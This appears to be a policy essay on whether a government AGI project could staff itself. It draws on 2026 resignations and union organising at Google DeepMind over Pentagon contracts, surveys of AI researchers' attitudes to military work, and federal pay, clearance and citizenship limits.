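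Turner's plan relied on Dean's importance to Google. In a summary for his newsletter, turntrout, he writes that Dean could have forced the company to add restrictions or drop the deal by threatening to leave. Turner proposed that Dean lead a body to review military uses, but Dean did not take up the idea, and Turner believes Dean never used his leverage. Dean apparently never threatened to leave, so nobody knows whether that would have worked. The episode shows that a researcher can sympathise with a cause, and sign a legal brief for it, without being willing to risk a career for it.

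Turner left because he thought people and institutions had abandoned their ethical commitments under pressure. In an article for Transformer, he called on colleagues who had once pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons to explain how staying was consistent with the pledge, say they no longer held it, or quit. He dismissed the idea that they could do more good by steering Google from within, saying their influence had not produced "a single binding provision".

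A Google director resigned in June over the Pentagon contracts, saying management had "lost its moral compass" and that the decision to leave had become "unavoidable" (Collins 2026, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*). Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, and Liguori, a research engineer who had joined DeepMind in 2023, left in October. Kirsch had said in April that he was "incredibly ashamed" and "speechless" that Google would let the military use its models for classified tasks.

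Liguori, who worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently, told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that she had come to think of such projects as "building the nice face of the devil". She objected to the Pentagon deal and to Project Nimbus, Google's contract with Israel. The day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, she stopped work, using sick leave and holiday. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports her saying that she could not stay at a company that would help kill people or make it easier to escalate a war. She went further in her resignation letter, writing that she no longer believed the general-purpose AI DeepMind was racing to develop would do more good than harm.

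These objections would affect a government project in different ways. Turner wanted enforceable limits and independent review, so a project that offered both might conceivably have recruited someone like him. Kirsch complained about classified work, which would make up most of the project. Safeguards would probably not satisfy Liguori, who had lost faith in the technology itself. Biddle distinguishes her from a wave of researchers who have quit over fears that AI might turn against humanity. Some of those researchers might also stay away from a national race to AGI, even if the government promised never to put the system in a weapon.

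### The union drive at DeepMind

Employees in London have tried to gain a say without resigning. They began organising in February 2025, after Google dropped its pledge on weapons, according to a WIRED report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). In May 2026, Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind voted 98 per cent in favour of seeking recognition, Fortune (2026) reported. Only existing union members could vote, so the figure is weak evidence of opinion across the whole office.

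Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). After the talks, employees felt that Google had not taken them seriously. John Chadfield, a union official, said management had handed the matter to human resources staff, who treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google replied that it had acted in good faith and had listened to employees on both sides.

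On 12 November the Communication Workers Union and Unite applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that resolves disputes between unions and employers. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot whose result would legally bind Google. WIRED put the number of eligible staff at about 1,000, all in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn gives 1,200. The vote had not taken place when she wrote on 1 December.

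The organisers want the right to refuse work on particular projects for ethical reasons, especially on technology that would let armies automate killing. They also plan to demand that Google end its contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. Employees told Steinhorn that, according to management, a union may legally negotiate over matters such as hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts its members work on. If Google is right, the employees could win the ballot and still have no legal way to press their main demand.

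A right to refuse would matter most if the government built its project by absorbing the existing companies. Researchers in London could then decline the work and keep their jobs, and the project would have to manage without them. But a British union would have no standing to bargain with the US government, which could leave the London office out. The union drive would have more effect on an American project if it spread, and the organisers hope employees of OpenAI and Anthropic will copy it in the UK. One organiser told Steinhorn that Americans in the field worry more about AI's threat to humanity than about military contracts, though that worry might also lead them to organise.

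When Liguori resigned from DeepMind, she published an employment contract that barred researchers for life from criticising the company. After the bad publicity, DeepMind began looking at how to change the clause for people who had already signed it. One departing engineer could therefore move the company on this smaller matter, although hundreds of her colleagues had failed to change what it lets the Pentagon do.

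### Why the resignations have not changed Google's course

The main reply to the pessimistic case is that Google has not reversed course. It signed the Pentagon contract despite the April letter and Turner's petition, and has kept it since the resignations. Only a handful of people have publicly left Google or OpenAI over these deals, fewer than the dozen or so who left Google over Project Maven. Not all of them were people whose loss would slow the training of a frontier model. Kalinowski worked on hardware and Liguori on electricity grids. The people who build the models are better represented among those who signed letters, most of whom appear to have stayed.

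Google can also hire replacements. Many young researchers would like to work at DeepMind, and some would soon learn to do the work of those who left. Steinhorn's interviewees doubt that replacing them would be so easy, but they are organising a union and have an interest in seeming indispensable. Their doubt is more convincing about the few people who direct the training of a model than about the 1,000 or more whom the union would represent.

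People who hold the pessimistic view can answer that resignations understate how many people would refuse a government offer, because quitting over a contract means giving up a salary and colleagues, and turning down a job at a guarded site does not. But the letters overstate the number, since signers give up little and many asked only for two limits on how the military uses AI. The number who would refuse probably lies between the handful who resigned and the thousand or so who signed, a range too wide to settle whether a project could fill a core team of a few hundred.

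The answer also depends on how the government set up the project. If it recruited people one by one, refusing would be easy and the pessimists' case would be strongest. If it merged the leading companies, as Aschenbrenner expected, researchers would already be working for the project and would have to resign to refuse. In 2026 most of those who objected to their employers' military contracts did not resign.

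## What would decide whether researchers join

Disagreements about whether a government AGI project could find its staff concern four points: whether protest against an employer's contract predicts refusal of a government job, what exactly researchers object to, how many of them the rules on pay and clearance would exclude, and how many the project would need. Between 2019 and 2021, several teams surveyed engineers and AI researchers about military work. But nobody seems to have asked leading researchers whether they would join a classified AGI project, so the evidence on all four points is indirect.

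### From protest to refusal

Open protest has involved a small and falling share of Google's workforce. Nearly 4,000 people signed the 2018 letter against Project Maven, just under 5 per cent of the roughly 85,000 employees at Alphabet, Google's parent company. About 1,000 signed the 2026 letter against the classified Gemini contract, or about 0.6 per cent of roughly 180,000 employees. The fall doesn't prove that employees now accept military work, because Google had made protest harder and riskier in the meantime. The share was probably several times higher at Google DeepMind, where more than 250 of several thousand employees signed Alex Turner's petition.

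Very few signers resigned. About a dozen people left in 2018, or 0.3 per cent of the number who signed. In 2026, four people left Google publicly over its military contracts, or 0.4 per cent. These ratios are rough because some who left may not have signed, and others may have left without saying why.

In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues reported an autumn 2019 survey of 524 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences. Thirty-one per cent said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. The gap between that figure and the dozen people who resigned over Maven suggests that many researchers overestimate their readiness to quit, although Maven was not such a weapon and threatening to resign is a smaller step than resigning.

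Refusing a government job, however, would be more like avoiding a project than resigning from a company. Among respondents who opposed work on autonomous weapons, 42 per cent said they would resign or threaten to, but 75 per cent said they would avoid working on the weapons themselves. Those figures imply that about 55 per cent of the whole sample would have avoided the work. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, found a similar pattern in a survey for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). When they described a battlefield contract to AI professionals, the most common response was to avoid the project, and few people would have resigned or protested in public. Some also said that concerns about the Pentagon had already affected where they chose to work.

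Counting protesters also misses people who would volunteer. Across all the contracts that Aiken and her colleagues described to respondents, 36 per cent said they would express interest in joining the project, and 20 per cent said they would avoid it. Google's employees had a contract imposed on them, whereas a project that recruits volunteers can ignore objectors as long as enough other people apply. The number of petition signatures, whether high or low, is therefore a poor guide to whether the project could recruit enough people.

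### What researchers object to

The government could offer limits on how its AI is used if researchers object only to particular uses, but it can do little to attract them if they reject all military work. The surveys of 2019 to 2021 suggest that their objections depend on the use. Among the researchers Zhang and colleagues surveyed, 58 per cent strongly opposed others in their field working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20 per cent for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6 per cent for military logistics.

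The CSET survey included an experiment on the same question. Between March and May 2020, Aiken and colleagues emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies, and 160 responded. Of the 140 who gave their general view of working on Pentagon-funded AI projects, 38 per cent were positive, 39 per cent neutral and 24 per cent negative. Respondents then read one of five contract descriptions. When the contract was for predicting extreme weather to help American disaster relief, 86 per cent (18 of 21) were willing to work on it. When it was for augmented-reality headsets to make American soldiers more effective in combat, much like Microsoft's IVAS, 42 per cent (8 of 19) were willing, though both groups were tiny.

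RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, ran a larger survey of 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021 (Edwards, 2022, *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley*). They included Silicon Valley workers, defence contractor employees and graduates of leading computer science departments. At least a third of those at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. CSET later compared its own survey with RAND's and reported that 71 per cent of RAND's respondents were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. They were "overwhelmingly comfortable" with protective uses and non-battlefield uses, such as managing supplies or responding to natural disasters. CSET pointed out that RAND asked whether people were comfortable with a use, not whether they would work on it.

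The objections in these surveys closely resemble the red lines of 2026, which makes the general finding more credible than any single survey would.

The percentages themselves are less reliable. Only 4 per cent of the people CSET contacted responded, and only about 1 per cent of those RAND contacted. Zhang and her colleagues had a response rate of 17 per cent, but the people who answered were more likely to work in universities than those who did not. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies* discloses that two Pentagon offices funded RAND's survey. That funding may have affected who chose to reply. All three surveys also predate ChatGPT, the war in Gaza and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, any of which may have changed people's minds.

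A much larger recent survey does little to update them. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers that 4,260 AI researchers gave University College London in June and July 2024. The paper covers military AI only in a question about how governments should change their funding, where respondents showed "much weaker enthusiasm" for it than for healthcare and education. A researcher could oppose a budget increase and still accept a job. More than three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so staff at the leading companies had little influence on the results.

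An AGI project would not fit easily into any of the uses these surveys asked about. A majority of CSET's respondents said they would be more willing to work for the Pentagon if the money funded only basic research, and building an AGI might look like basic research to the people doing it. But the finished system could plan logistics, monitor a population or direct weapons, and the government would decide which. Promises about its use might win over people who object only to particular applications, if they believed the promises. In 2020 CSET asked whether the Pentagon's newly adopted ethical principles for AI made people more willing to work for it. More than half said the principles made no difference, and two-thirds had not heard of them.

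Which agency runs the project might therefore matter as much as the promises. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers working in the United States gave the American military an average of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 3 for trust to develop AI in the public interest, while the American public gave it 1.56. In general, researchers trusted their country's government more than its military, which favours the civilian model that Chessen and Martell proposed. Yet most of the CSET respondents who rated DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, viewed it favourably, so a military sponsor with a reputation for interesting science would not necessarily put them off. Respondents also chose interesting problems more often than any other benefit of Pentagon work.

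Aschenbrenner expected researchers to join out of a sense of duty in the race with China. More than three-quarters of each group in RAND's survey regarded China and Russia as serious threats. But the machine-learning researchers in Zhang and colleagues' survey rated the risks of US-China competition the least important of 13 issues for companies and governments to manage, well below the public's rating. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the question's wording was partly responsible. In CSET's survey, 40 per cent of those who already felt positive about Pentagon work said that a greater foreign threat would make them more willing to do it, compared with 9 per cent of those who felt negative. An appeal to patriotism would probably work best on people who already felt positive about the work.

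### Pay, clearance and citizenship

A researcher who has no objection to the work may still be unable to take the job or unwilling to accept the government's terms. Federal pay is the most obvious obstacle. Agencies can pay outside experts on temporary appointments no more than the top of the ordinary federal scale, about $163,000 a year in 2025 before local adjustments. Even War Force pays no more than $197,200. Leading AI companies pay their most valued researchers millions of dollars a year, much of it in shares. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed how common such offers were.

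Shares cause a legal problem as well as a financial one. Federal criminal law forbids government employees from taking part in matters that would directly affect their financial interests. Ethics officials treat company shares as a possible conflict as soon as an employee receives them, even if the employee cannot yet sell them. A researcher with a stake in OpenAI would almost certainly have to give it up or obtain a waiver before working on a government rival to OpenAI's models. Somewhat looser rules apply to "special government employees", who may keep an outside salary, but they can serve for only 130 days a year, which would suit an emergency better than a project lasting several years.

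The government could avoid most of these difficulties by hiring a company and leaving the researchers on its payroll. The company would set their pay and bill the government for the work. The conflict-of-interest rules for federal employees generally do not apply to a contractor's staff, so the researchers could keep their shares, although agencies must still prevent the company itself from gaining an unfair advantage. The University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory under contract during the Manhattan Project, and the merged venture that Aschenbrenner imagined would work similarly. But contractors may not make decisions that the law reserves for officials, and an agency needs its own experts to judge their work. The government would still have to attract a smaller number of highly skilled people at federal salaries to supervise the contractor's work.

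Contractors, like federal employees, need security clearances. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence takes at least six months and often more than a year. Some agencies grant interim clearances that save several months, but others restrict interim clearances so tightly that they are of little use. Past drug use can disqualify applicants, and agencies differ in how strictly they apply the rules. With enough notice, the government could clear people while they stayed in their current jobs, so delay is a smaller obstacle than ineligibility.

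The citizenship requirement would exclude far more people, because generally only US citizens can hold a clearance. Among the AI professionals in CSET's sample who gave their citizenship, 81 per cent were Americans. The proportion is much lower among new specialists. According to a White House report, non-citizens earned 59 per cent of the AI-related doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022. Officials can grant foreigners limited access to some classified material, but it would be awkward to employ a large part of a core research team on that basis.

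In June 2026 the Commerce Department briefly used export controls to bar Anthropic, a leading AI company, from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company shut off all access to them late on Friday 12 June. The order applied to foreigners inside and outside the United States, "including foreign national Anthropic employees", according to a company statement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium*. Anthropic said it had to disable the models for all its customers to be sure of complying.

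The order lasted less than three weeks. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing its national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that access began to return the next day.

While the order was in force, the economics blog Marginal Revolution argued that foreign researchers were a significant share of the companies' best staff and that the order would make them much harder to recruit. The order ended too soon to test that prediction, but it showed that officials were prepared to cut foreign researchers off from models their own employer had built. A classified project would cut them off permanently unless the government made exceptions, as it did for the Italian-born Enrico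 Fermi, who directed the first nuclear reactor for the Manhattan Project in 1942 and became an American citizen only in 1944.

### How many people the project would need

The usual starting point is Aschenbrenner's guess of a few hundred core researchers. A simple calculation shows how quickly the obstacles could shrink the pool. The figures for attitudes come from CSET's survey, and the rest are illustrative.

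If there were 2,000 leading researchers and half could obtain a clearance, 1,000 would remain. If a third of those accepted the pay and conditions, that would leave 333. If only those who feel positive or neutral about Pentagon work (77 per cent) were willing to join, the project could recruit 257 people. If only those who feel positive (38 per cent) were willing, it could recruit 127. A project that needed 300 people would fall short in both cases.

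CSET did not sample leading researchers, so the percentages may be badly wrong for them. The steps may also overlap, because somebody who has accepted the conditions of a classified government job has probably already decided they can live with its purpose. In that case, the calculation may count the same refusal twice. If the overlap were complete, all 333 would join and the project would have enough people.

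Better pay would also change the result. If contractor salaries raised the share who accepted the conditions from a third to a half, 500 people would remain before the last step. Of those, 385 would be positive or neutral, including 190 who were positive. To fill its posts, the project would then need to persuade many of the neutral group, whose views no survey has examined closely.

Automated research could reduce the number of people the project needs. Andrew Curran, a commentator on AI, has argued that it could replace researchers who refuse to join. In the example above, a project that needed only 120 people could fill its posts from the 127 who felt positive alone. Curran's argument is stronger for a project that starts late. The first automated researchers would be models from the existing companies, so the government would need at least one company to hand over a capable model without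 restricting its use. It would also need people who could tell whether the automated work was sound, and each would be harder to replace if there were fewer of them.

Andreas Kirsch, a former DeepMind researcher, has warned that if AI replaced the researchers, nobody would be left to object. If Curran is right, employees would have the most influence before the project had a system that could do their work, and researchers who helped build it would be giving up their power to refuse later.
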